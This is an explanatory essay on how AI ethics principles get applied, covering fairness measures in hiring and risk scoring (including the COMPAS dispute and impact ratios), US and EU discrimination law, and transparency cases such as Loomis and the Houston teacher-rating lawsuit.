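# Who decides whether an AI system breaches an ethics principle

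## Ethics principles and the bodies that judge AI systems by them

An AI ethics principle is a broad value, such as fairness, transparency or human oversight, that comes without a test for when someone has breached it. Governments, companies, professional associations and charities have published many such principles, most of them since 2017. A principle makes a difference to a particular person only when somebody applies it to a particular product and concludes, with reasons, that the system did or did not breach it in a particular use. Such a conclusion is a finding, and any body that makes findings is an adjudicator, whether or not it can enforce them.

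### What the codes contain

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) sorts the contents of 200 codes and guidelines from 37 countries into 17 principles. Nearly two thirds of the documents dated from 2017 to 2019. About 98% offered non-binding guidance, 4.5% proposed stricter regulation (a document could do both), and only 2% contained practical tools for applying a principle. The team read five languages and started from two existing collections, so it certainly missed some codes.

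The codes agree mostly on vocabulary. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that they converge on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but differ on what those words mean, whom they concern and how to apply them. In an example Corrêa and colleagues repeat from another survey, a 2018 Chinese white paper treated collecting more data than people had consented to as compatible with privacy, while an Indian strategy paper called for the public to learn enough to give effective consent.

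Two intergovernmental codes have especially wide official backing. One is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, a forum of mostly wealthy democracies. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the Recommendation's principles. It lists fairness, between diversity and social justice, among the values that "AI actors" (anyone with an active role in building or running a system) should respect. It gives human oversight as an example of a safeguard, which AI actors should implement "in a manner appropriate to the context". It is more detailed on transparency. People should know when they are dealing with AI, they should get an explanation of an output "where feasible and useful", and those whom it harms should have enough information to challenge it. The Recommendation does not specify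 who would hear such a challenge, and it contains no threshold for any of the three principles. OECD recommendations are "not legally binding", but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to do their best to follow them.

The other is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural organisation, whose 193 member states all adopted it in November 2021. It goes further than the OECD text on most points. AI actors should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory outcomes, and victims should have an effective remedy. Responsibility must always be traceable to a person or a legal entity, and humans should as a rule make life-and-death decisions. A person whose rights a decision affects should be able to learn the reasons for it and put objections to a "designated staff member" who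 has the power to correct the decision. Neither text provides anything closer to a judge than this staff member, who works for the organisation under complaint.

When principles conflict, as when an explanation would expose private data, UNESCO calls for a "contextual assessment" but does not say who should make it. It says member states should create mechanisms to investigate and redress harm. It also says states and international organisations should write standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but does not include fairness in that list.

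### Mittelstadt's argument, and the reply

Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this gap results from how such codes are written. They need the agreement of so many parties with different interests that only very abstract wording is acceptable to all of them. Fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally disagree about what they require, and this disagreement stays hidden until someone turns the word into a rule.

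Turning an ethics principle into a rule takes several steps, from the principle to a mid-level norm and then to a technical requirement. Each step involves a new moral choice that depends on the technology, the setting and local expectations, so each needs its own justification. People who agree on a principle can still disagree about what it requires. For example, two people can both want fair hiring, while one wants equal success rates for men and women and the other wants the same pass mark for everybody.

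Medicine's principles are equally abstract, but Mittelstadt thinks they work because medicine has institutions to apply and enforce them. Ethics committees work through hard cases, licensing boards can end a career, and malpractice law lets patients sue. The main professional bodies in computing can at most expel a member, who can carry on working because the job generally requires no licence. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of professional conduct, which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations absorbed it into their culture and enforced it. His remedies include binding accountability structures, independent audits, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and case studies that could build up a body of precedents.

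Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) made a similar complaint in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*. They pointed to human rights, which are also abstract but come with the missing method for judging breaches and courts to apply it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that restricts free expression must show that the restriction has a basis in law, serves one of a short list of purposes and goes no further than necessary. Courts have applied that test for decades, and their rulings guide later cases.

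Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, replies to Mittelstadt by accepting that principles do not decide cases and giving them a different role. Yilma draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that principles are the background against which people interpret and apply more specific rules. Principles can also come before the rules, and Yilma calls guidelines such as those the European Commission's expert group published in 2019 a "temporary way station" to legislation. The EU AI Act, a binding regulation, came into force in August 2024. *Recital 27* of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, cites the group's seven non-binding principles, makes them a basis for voluntary codes of conduct and encourages standards bodies to take them into account.

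This reply has held up better than Mittelstadt expected. He thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term, but the Act arrived five years later. It remains an exception, though. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists 13 AI instruments that major supranational bodies issued between 2018 and August 2025, and the Act is the only regulation among them. Mittelstadt's argument about what settles a case still stands, and if anything the recital supports it. Its account of fairness includes avoiding discriminatory impacts and unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law", so anyone who wants to know whether a system has crossed that line has to consult discrimination law.

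### What a finding needs

In an invented example, a software firm sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. The firm is the provider, the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. A supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and it rejects every applicant who scores below 70. A woman returning to work after six years at home with her children scores 64. She suspects that the tool penalises career breaks and so works against women.

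Her complaint needs an authoritative norm, a rule that binds the supermarket or that the supermarket has accepted. A statute against sex discrimination qualifies, and for some purposes so does a clause in the contract with the software firm, but "Hiring should be fair" does not. A company's own principles can serve for internal checks. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that in-house auditors use them as a "North Star" before launch while formal standards are missing. This is useful, but the company still writes the rule and judges its own compliance. For defence systems, *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) instead proposed that an independent board with members from several interest groups turn the principles into criteria.

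The complaint must also specify which version of the tool it concerns, at which cut-off, for which jobs and over which months. Judging it then requires an observable measure that stands in for the norm, such as the share of women who score at least 70 compared with the share of men. Other measures can support the opposite conclusion, so the choice of measure may decide the outcome.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on AI agents, defines a record E as answering a question D only if some procedure, working from E alone, reliably recovers the true answer to D. This criterion covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, but not statistical questions about a whole pattern of behaviour. The same distinction applies to CV screening. A good log of one application can show whether a recruiter opened it before the rejection went out. However complete, that log can't show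 whether the tool passes fewer women than men, and a rejected woman can see only her own rejection.

Finally, some body must have jurisdiction, meaning the power to decide this kind of question about this party. A local employment court may have power over the supermarket but not over a software firm abroad. An auditor can examine only what the contract allows.

### Model, system and use

Disputes about AI often go wrong because "the AI" can refer to several things. The AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. In a CV-screening product, for example, it is the part that reads a CV and produces a number. The AI system is the whole product, including its interface, settings and thresholds. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the EU AI Act uses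 nearly the same words. A use is one deployer running the system on one group of people for one purpose.

The same model can meet an ethics principle in one use and breach it in another. Suppose the CV model takes off ten points for any career break longer than a year. The supermarket runs it on 100 men and 100 women applying for trainee jobs straight from school. Almost none of them have had a career break, and 40 men and 39 women reach the cut-off. The supermarket then uses the same model and cut-off for 100 men and 100 women applying to manage stores. Many of these women have taken time out for children, and 40 men and 22 women reach the cut-off. An adjudicator who compares pass rates could clear the trainee use and demand a justification for the other. A charity might use the same scores only to decide which CVs its recruiters read first, though they read every CV. Because the charity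 rejects nobody on score alone, the argument would be about how much the scores influence the recruiters.

When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, it required a written warning that nobody had validated the score on Wisconsin's population. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) discusses that ruling and notes that a model's performance can vary a good deal between populations, which makes old validation studies a poor substitute for a test on the people concerned. Companies have a motive to imply that a test covered more than it did. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) describes an audit of the hiring firm HireVue that concentrated on its assessments of new graduates, but the company's public wording suggested that the auditors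 had found its products free of bias.

Updates cause a similar difficulty. If an auditor examines the CV tool in March and the software firm retrains the model in June, the audit's finding still holds for the March version but may not hold for the new one. The same problem arises if the supermarket moves the cut-off from 70 to 80 without changing the model. UNESCO allows for such changes by suggesting that certification schemes include regular monitoring and, if necessary, re-certification. The rejected applicant needs an examination of the version that scored her, but Cen and colleagues point out that the developer may have updated or retired it before anyone can examine it.

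### Who makes findings, and what they issue

Five kinds of adjudicator could take up the CV tool, and each would produce a different document.

| Adjudicator | Product | What it might contain about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and certification bodies | Certificate | The software firm's product or procedures meet a named technical standard |
| Audit firms | Audit opinion | From January to March, women's and men's pass rates differed by a given amount |
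| Ombudsmen and equality bodies | Recommendation | The cut-off appears to disadvantage women, and the supermarket should review it |
| Regulators | Regulatory decision | The supermarket broke a rule within the regulator's remit and must change its practice |
| Courts | Judgment | The supermarket is, or is not, liable to this applicant |

Standards bodies write the technical rules, and a certifier usually checks a product or a management process against them before any particular person complains. A certificate can therefore be accurate without addressing what happened to the woman who scored 64. "Audit" is a looser term. Nandi applies it to work by in-house teams, contractors paid by the company, and outsiders such as journalists and academics, and finds no agreed procedure across them. The value of an audit opinion depends largely on its scope and the auditor's independence.

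An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies or firms in a given sector, and an equality body investigates complaints of discrimination. Either can often investigate without the cost of a lawsuit, but the result is usually advice that the organization can ignore, with some damage to its reputation. Regulators can issue orders and often fines, subject to appeal. A court can order compensation, and its reasoning may bind or guide later courts, but it generally acts only after someone brings a claim and decides only the dispute between the parties.

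### Burden and standard of proof

Any of these bodies may be unable to establish what happened, and courts have explicit rules for that. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains unproved. Cen and colleagues describe it more fully as the responsibility for raising an issue, producing evidence on it and persuading whoever decides. Suppose the software firm has deleted the old model and nobody can establish whether it marked applicants down for career breaks. Either the applicant or the supermarket then loses, depending on which of them has the burden of proof.

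The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Suppose the applicant has the burden of proof and obtains enough data to persuade the court that there is a 60% chance the penalty for career breaks kept her from getting the interview. That meets the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", but falls far short of the criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt".

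## Fairness: which measure shows a breach

A rejected applicant who says a CV tool is unfair to women needs a way to measure unfairness. Computer scientists have defined many measures, and four recur in arguments about hiring tools and risk scores.

Suppose a tool selects some applicants and rejects the others, and someone later learns which were qualified. Each group of applicants then divides into true positives (TP, qualified and selected), false negatives (FN, qualified but rejected), false positives (FP, unqualified but selected) and true negatives (TN, unqualified and rejected). Each measure requires one rate calculated from these counts to be the same in every group.

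| Measure | Rate that must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants whom the tool selects | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants whom it selects | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants whom it selects | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) |

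The names are easy to mix up. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues call the first measure statistical parity in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), and they warn that some researchers use "predictive parity" to mean calibration, a related property of scores. The term "equal opportunity" comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

The measures also need different evidence. Checking demographic parity requires only a list of who applied, who got through and which group each person belongs to. The other three require knowing who was qualified, which an employer rarely learns about people it turned down.

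### The COMPAS dispute

A risk score fits the same table if "selected" means labelled higher risk and "qualified" means the person later reoffends. The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, the reoffending score at issue in the Wisconsin ruling. The dispute began in May 2016, when ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and followed the criminal records of 7,214 defendants for two years. They counted any score above 4 on COMPAS's 1-to-10 scale as higher risk.

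Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants had a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants. COMPAS therefore failed both predictive equality and equal opportunity by a wide margin.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended the scores by citing predictive parity. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of those who were black and 59% of those who were white reoffended, so a high score meant roughly the same thing to a judge whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the customers, mainly judges, and that the scores looked very different to the people they had wrongly marked as future criminals.

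Both sides could get their figures from the same table of results. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how, using an equation that links the rates within any one group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. FPR is the false positive rate, which predictive equality compares. PPV is the positive predictive value, which predictive parity compares. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Equal opportunity compares 1 − FNR.

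In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If Northpointe had redesigned the score so that in both groups 61% of the people it flagged reoffended and it caught 63% of reoffenders, the equation would give a false positive rate of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap ProPublica found would remain, and closing it would mean giving up one of the other two equalities.

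Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. They required calibration, meaning that in each group, about 30% of the people scored as a 30% risk reoffend. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders to do so too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof covers human judges as well as software.

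The measures are not equally good for every purpose, and some depend more than others on accurate records of outcomes. The Broward base rates count arrests, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the predictive values, the basis of Northpointe's defence, but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates behind ProPublica's accusation.

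Equalising the rates has a drawback too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues looked for the rules that would best protect public safety while meeting either demographic parity or predictive equality, and found that these rules set a different cut-off for each race. A court might, for instance, detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. This means giving up a single cut-off, which holds everybody to the same standard and is also a recognisable idea of fairness.

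### A hiring tool in numbers

Hiring disputes often start from demographic parity because the data are easier to get. In the United States the usual summary is the impact ratio, which Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, define as follows:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that four US federal agencies published in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. New York City's bias audit law uses the ratio but sets no minimum.

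Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. Tool A selects 300 men and 225 women, all of them qualified. That is 75% of the qualified people in each group, so the tool meets equal opportunity. It selects nobody unqualified, so it also meets predictive equality and predictive parity. (Chouldechova's equation allows this because a PPV of 100% makes the right-hand side zero for both groups. Real tools make mistakes and seldom have a PPV of 100%.) But the tool selects 30% of all the men and 22.5% of all the women, so its impact ratio is 0.225 / 0.300 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

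Tool B selects 300 men and 255 women, which raises the ratio to 0.85. It passes the four-fifths rule but fails a measure that tool A met, and which measure it fails depends on whether the 30 extra women are qualified. If they are, tool B selects 85% of qualified women and only 75% of qualified men, so men could complain under equal opportunity. If they are not, equal opportunity is still met, but the tool now makes false positives among women and none among men.

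Tool B also runs into a second test, statistical significance. This concerns how easily chance could have produced a gap, and the usual calculation divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and r is the overall selection rate. For tool B, r is 555 / 2,000 = 0.2775, the standard error is about 0.020, and z = 0.045 / 0.020, or about 2.25. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. If a tool favoured neither sex, a gap as large as tool B's would occur by chance in roughly one in 40 comparisons.

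A small employer can have the opposite problem. It picks 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women.

| Case | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 300 of 1,000 | 225 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 3.81 |
| Tool B | 300 of 1,000 | 255 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 2.25 |
| Small employer | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The small employer has the worst ratio of the three and the weakest evidence. Selecting one more woman would have raised its ratio to 0.80. With the same percentages and 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap would be 6.8 standard errors.

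In very large samples, by contrast, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If a tool selects 30.0% of a million men and 29.8% of a million women, the gap exceeds three standard errors, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.993. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that courts should see the size of a disparity because a significance test alone does not show it.

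The ratio also depends on the cut-off score someone chooses. Filippi and colleagues analysed scores from 0 to 100 that ten models at a recruitment company had given to 77,460 candidates. They applied the 0.8 threshold to sex and ethnicity for each model, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, the result at the company's real cut-off of 50 differed from the result when the median score was the cut-off.

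### Disparate impact in the United States

In US law, a neutral practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school diploma and aptitude tests for promotion, which kept most of its black employees out of better jobs. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the steps that courts have followed since. Applicants are now using those steps against the software firm Workday in *Mobley v. Workday*.

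The claimant first identifies a specific practice that looks neutral, then shows that it has a statistically significant impact on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that another practice would have met the employer's needs with less impact and that the employer refused to adopt it.

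On the second step, the disparity, a claimant against tool B would cite the difference of 2.25 standard errors, and the employer would cite the ratio of 0.85. The choice of which applicants to compare can matter even more. Tool A selects 30% of all male applicants and 22.5% of all female applicants, but 75% of qualified applicants of each sex. If a court compared only qualified applicants, there would be no disparity to justify. A dispute about who belongs in the applicant pool can therefore be a dispute about whether to apply demographic parity or equal opportunity.

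Business necessity requires a different kind of evidence. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), says the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Tool A's employer has an excellent answer if "qualified" means able to do the work, but a much weaker one if it means resembling the people the employer hired before.

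At the last step, claimants used to have little chance of finding an alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that machine learning has changed this. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but differ in their disparities, so a less discriminatory one nearly always exists and the firm should look for it. The burden still falls on the claimant, however, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) considers how someone with limited resources and limited information about the contested model could search for an alternative.

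Laufer and Raghavan (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, add that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work. A model can look accurate and less discriminatory on the data used to find it, then do worse on new applicants. They conclude that the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness. In the hiring example, if tool B's 30 extra women are qualified and the employer has room for them, tool B looks like a good alternative to tool A because it finds more qualified people with a smaller disparity. Somebody still has to decide whether the employer may favour qualified women over qualified men to achieve that result.

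The federal government has turned against the doctrine. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and require claimants to offer an alternative that serves the employer equally well. Under that approach, a ratio of 0.75 would do very little on its own to establish liability.

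The office's opinion does not bind the courts, and private claimants can still sue under the statute, but they may get less help from federal agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

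### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, illustrate it with a rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule does not mention sex but excludes far more women than men.

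Direct discrimination, by contrast, occurs when the decision-maker uses the protected characteristic itself or something inseparable from it, such as pregnancy. The law allows very few excuses for it. Repairing a tool by giving each group its own cut-off could be direct discrimination, because the repair openly uses the protected characteristic.

In a case of indirect discrimination, the claimant must first establish a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence to raise a reasonable suspicion that the practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, who can defend the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a less discriminatory way of reaching the same aim exists, the employer must use it. In the United States, the claimant has to prove that such an alternative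 exists, whereas in Europe the employer has to show that its choice is necessary.

"Particular disadvantage" has no fixed threshold. Wachter and colleagues collected the phrases that the Court of Justice of the EU has used, among them "considerably more" and "far more". Where the Court mentioned figures, it often looked only at the people who were disadvantaged. It accepted a prima facie case where women made up about 87% of the part-time workers whom a rule affected, and in another case 80% was enough. One of the Court's advisers thought that 60% would probably be quite insufficient. Tool A rejects 700 men and 775 women, so women make up 52.5% of the people it rejects. On this approach, Tool A might not need a justification, although it fails the American rule of thumb.

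In *Seymour-Smith* (1999) the Court described a better method, which is to compare the proportions of men and women who can satisfy the rule. The case concerned a British requirement of two years' employment before a worker could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a gap of 8.5 percentage points and a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought that this did not, on its face, show a considerable difference. Tool A is milder than the British rule if measured by the gap (7.5 points) but considerably worse if measured by the ratio (0.75), and the Court has never settled which measure to use.

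Justification is also open to dispute. An employer might defend tool A by its accuracy. Weerts and colleagues quote another scholar's view that most indirect discrimination by machine learning would pass the Court's test, but they are more doubtful. If past managers undervalued women, a model can predict those managers' choices very accurately and still be poor at finding good employees. The model may also be less accurate when the employer uses it on applicants who differ from those in the test set.

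### Can anyone automate European fairness law?

Wachter and colleagues argue that no fixed threshold can show a breach, because judges choose the comparison group, the relevant evidence and the tolerable gap to suit each case. They consider this flexibility deliberate and mostly desirable. Developers who wrote a threshold into their software would be taking over a decision that belongs to courts.

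The cases strongly support this argument. A claimant need not use statistics. In *Schnorbus*, German rules favoured some job applicants who had done military service, and the Court recognised the disadvantage to women without figures because only men had to serve. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar approach to exam software that had often failed to recognise a dark-skinned student's face. Weerts and colleagues report that her experience, together with published research on face recognition, was enough to shift the burden of proof to her university, though that interim judgment did not decide the case.

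The same disparity can also be judged differently depending on its history. In *YS v NK*, a pensioner complained that a cut to certain large pensions hit older men hardest. The Court's adviser answered that any such effect reflected men's existing advantage in pay and seniority, and that the cut could need less justification because it did not worsen economic inequality between the sexes. Weerts and colleagues infer that an adjudicator should consider whether an imbalance reinforces structural inequality. The four standard measures can't show this, because a ten-point gap against men counts the same as a ten-point gap against women.

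The contrast with the United States is less convincing, because neither the United States nor Europe has a formula for the whole case. The American four-fifths rule covers only the disparity. A judge still has to weigh business necessity, and Laufer and Raghavan reached their standard of reasonableness while working on American doctrine. The United States does have an agreed starting calculation, and Wachter and colleagues want something similar for Europe.

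Some of the flexibility that Wachter and colleagues describe is also hard to defend. In the early sex discrimination cases, courts could look only at women's share of the people a rule disadvantaged. This worked tolerably well because women were about half the population, but it fails small minorities such as Sikhs, who are about 0.8% of the population of England and Wales. If an employer refuses to hire men with beards, Sikhs make up only about 2% of those it excludes, because 37% of British men have facial hair. Wachter and colleagues say courts should instead compare a group's share of the people disadvantaged with its share of the people who benefit.

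Their own proposal is conditional demographic disparity, which makes that comparison among people who share some legitimate attribute R:

D_R > A_R

D_R is the protected group's share of the disadvantaged people with attribute R, and A_R is its share of the advantaged people with attribute R. Well-known graduate admissions figures from Berkeley illustrate the comparison. Across six departments, women were 46% of rejected applicants but only 32% of those admitted, which looks like bias against them. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After conditioning on department, women were 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted, a slight difference in their favour.

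The choice of R can decide the outcome. The CV tool, for example, takes off ten points for a long career break. If the supermarket compares only applicants with equally long breaks, it will probably find no disparity, because the penalty is the same for men and women. That comparison removes the effect the applicant is complaining about. Wachter and colleagues accept that courts must choose the conditioning factors and thresholds, and that their measure can't establish whether a disparity is illegal. Software can therefore compute the evidence, but a person with authority has to choose the comparison and judge the result.

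Later work mostly agrees. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) says the ban on indirect discrimination is closer to a standard than a rule, which makes breaches hard to identify in advance. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) says a court may find discrimination in a system that passes a fairness metric, or accept a disadvantage that the metric flags. It recommends using metrics to spot risks. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) finds the group measures analogous to the comparison made in indirect discrimination law but warns against treating the two as equivalent.

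Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained classifiers under fairness constraints and used the conditional measure to see whether developers could reduce bias while leaving judges room to consider context. They call their results preliminary. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) objects that the Act requires providers to avoid unfair bias without naming a metric, and proposes a framework of quantified criteria. Such a framework would make tests easier to compare and show providers what to measure, but a court would still have to decide whether the supermarket's reason for penalising career breaks was good enough.

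In practice, AI companies may choose the measure themselves. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a draft European standard on bias would have each provider choose and justify its own metrics and set its tolerances before testing.

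## Transparency: what explanation is owed

Suppose the woman who scored 64 on the CV tool complains that the supermarket was not transparent. She could mean any of four things.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it would mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Everyone the system affects | The supermarket tells applicants that software scores their CVs |
| Explanation | One person, about one decision | It tells her why she scored 64 |
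| Disclosure | The public, or the other side in a dispute | The software firm hands over the model, its weights or its test results |
| Access | A regulator or court | The firm lets an official examine the same material in confidence |

A system can satisfy one of these duties and breach another. A line on the application form gives an applicant notice but doesn't explain her score. Publishing all the firm's code would be very full disclosure, but she would probably still not know why she failed. A regulator might inspect the whole product while applicants don't know it exists.

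Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to tell people when they use automated decision-making. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 58 lets a data protection authority obtain any information it needs for its work. The notice and explanation duties apply mainly to decisions that are made without meaningful human input and have legal or similarly significant effects.

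Austria's data protection authority treated these duties as distinct in a decision published by the privacy campaign group noyb (2025). A company had calculated a "RiskIndicator" for someone and passed it on. The authority found separate breaches in the automated decision itself, the company's failure to give notice of it, and its inadequate reply to a request for access. Italy's ChatGPT decision also dealt with notice, among other issues.

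### Loomis: a score the defendant could see but not take apart

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report that included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision.

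Loomis had notice, since he saw the same scores as the judge. But Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. In an earlier case, *Gardner v. Florida*, a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report the defence had not seen. The test from that case was whether the defendant had a chance to deny or explain the information.

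The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided that Loomis had a chance to challenge his report and its scores. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including his number of previous arrests (12), and he could correct any wrong answers. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were inaccurate.

The court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it. It also ruled that a COMPAS score may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, and may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Besides the caution about validation in Wisconsin, each report must warn the judge that the maker has invoked secrecy to withhold its method. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which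 left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

The state court's reasoning works well for mistakes in the inputs. If a clerk had typed 12 arrests instead of 2, Loomis could have caught it. The reasoning helps him much less if COMPAS gives arrests too much weight. His expert testified that the sentencing judge did not know which state's population the software compared Loomis with. The court responded by warning judges about such gaps, but its cautions give no guidance on how far to discount a score.

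### Houston: a score nobody outside the company could check

Between 2011 and 2015 Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. It compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average, then converted the result into an index:

index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. Student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal in most of those years, and the district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

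SAS withheld its source code and other details of its method from both the teachers and the district. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students whose results counted towards their score. The district admitted that teachers could not recalculate their scores from this information. It also admitted that mistakes could occur, and that neither it nor any contractor checked the scores SAS sent. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's score.

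The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the school district. Under the case law of the regional federal appeals court, a public employer must give the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. That court had earlier sided with two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine retested because the samples no longer existed. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas agreed that teachers were also entitled to test the accuracy of their scores.

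"Accuracy" here meant only that SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question, and the teachers lost on it. One of their own experts had accepted that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between EVAAS scores and a teacher's effect on test results, and the court held that a government may rationally use a blunt tool. A tool can therefore meet that standard and still be too secret to justify a dismissal.

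The ruling was procedural and did not finally decide whether there was a breach. The district had asked the court to reject all the claims without a trial, and the court refused for the claim about checking scores. The parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended teacher dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able to meet" the court's standards.

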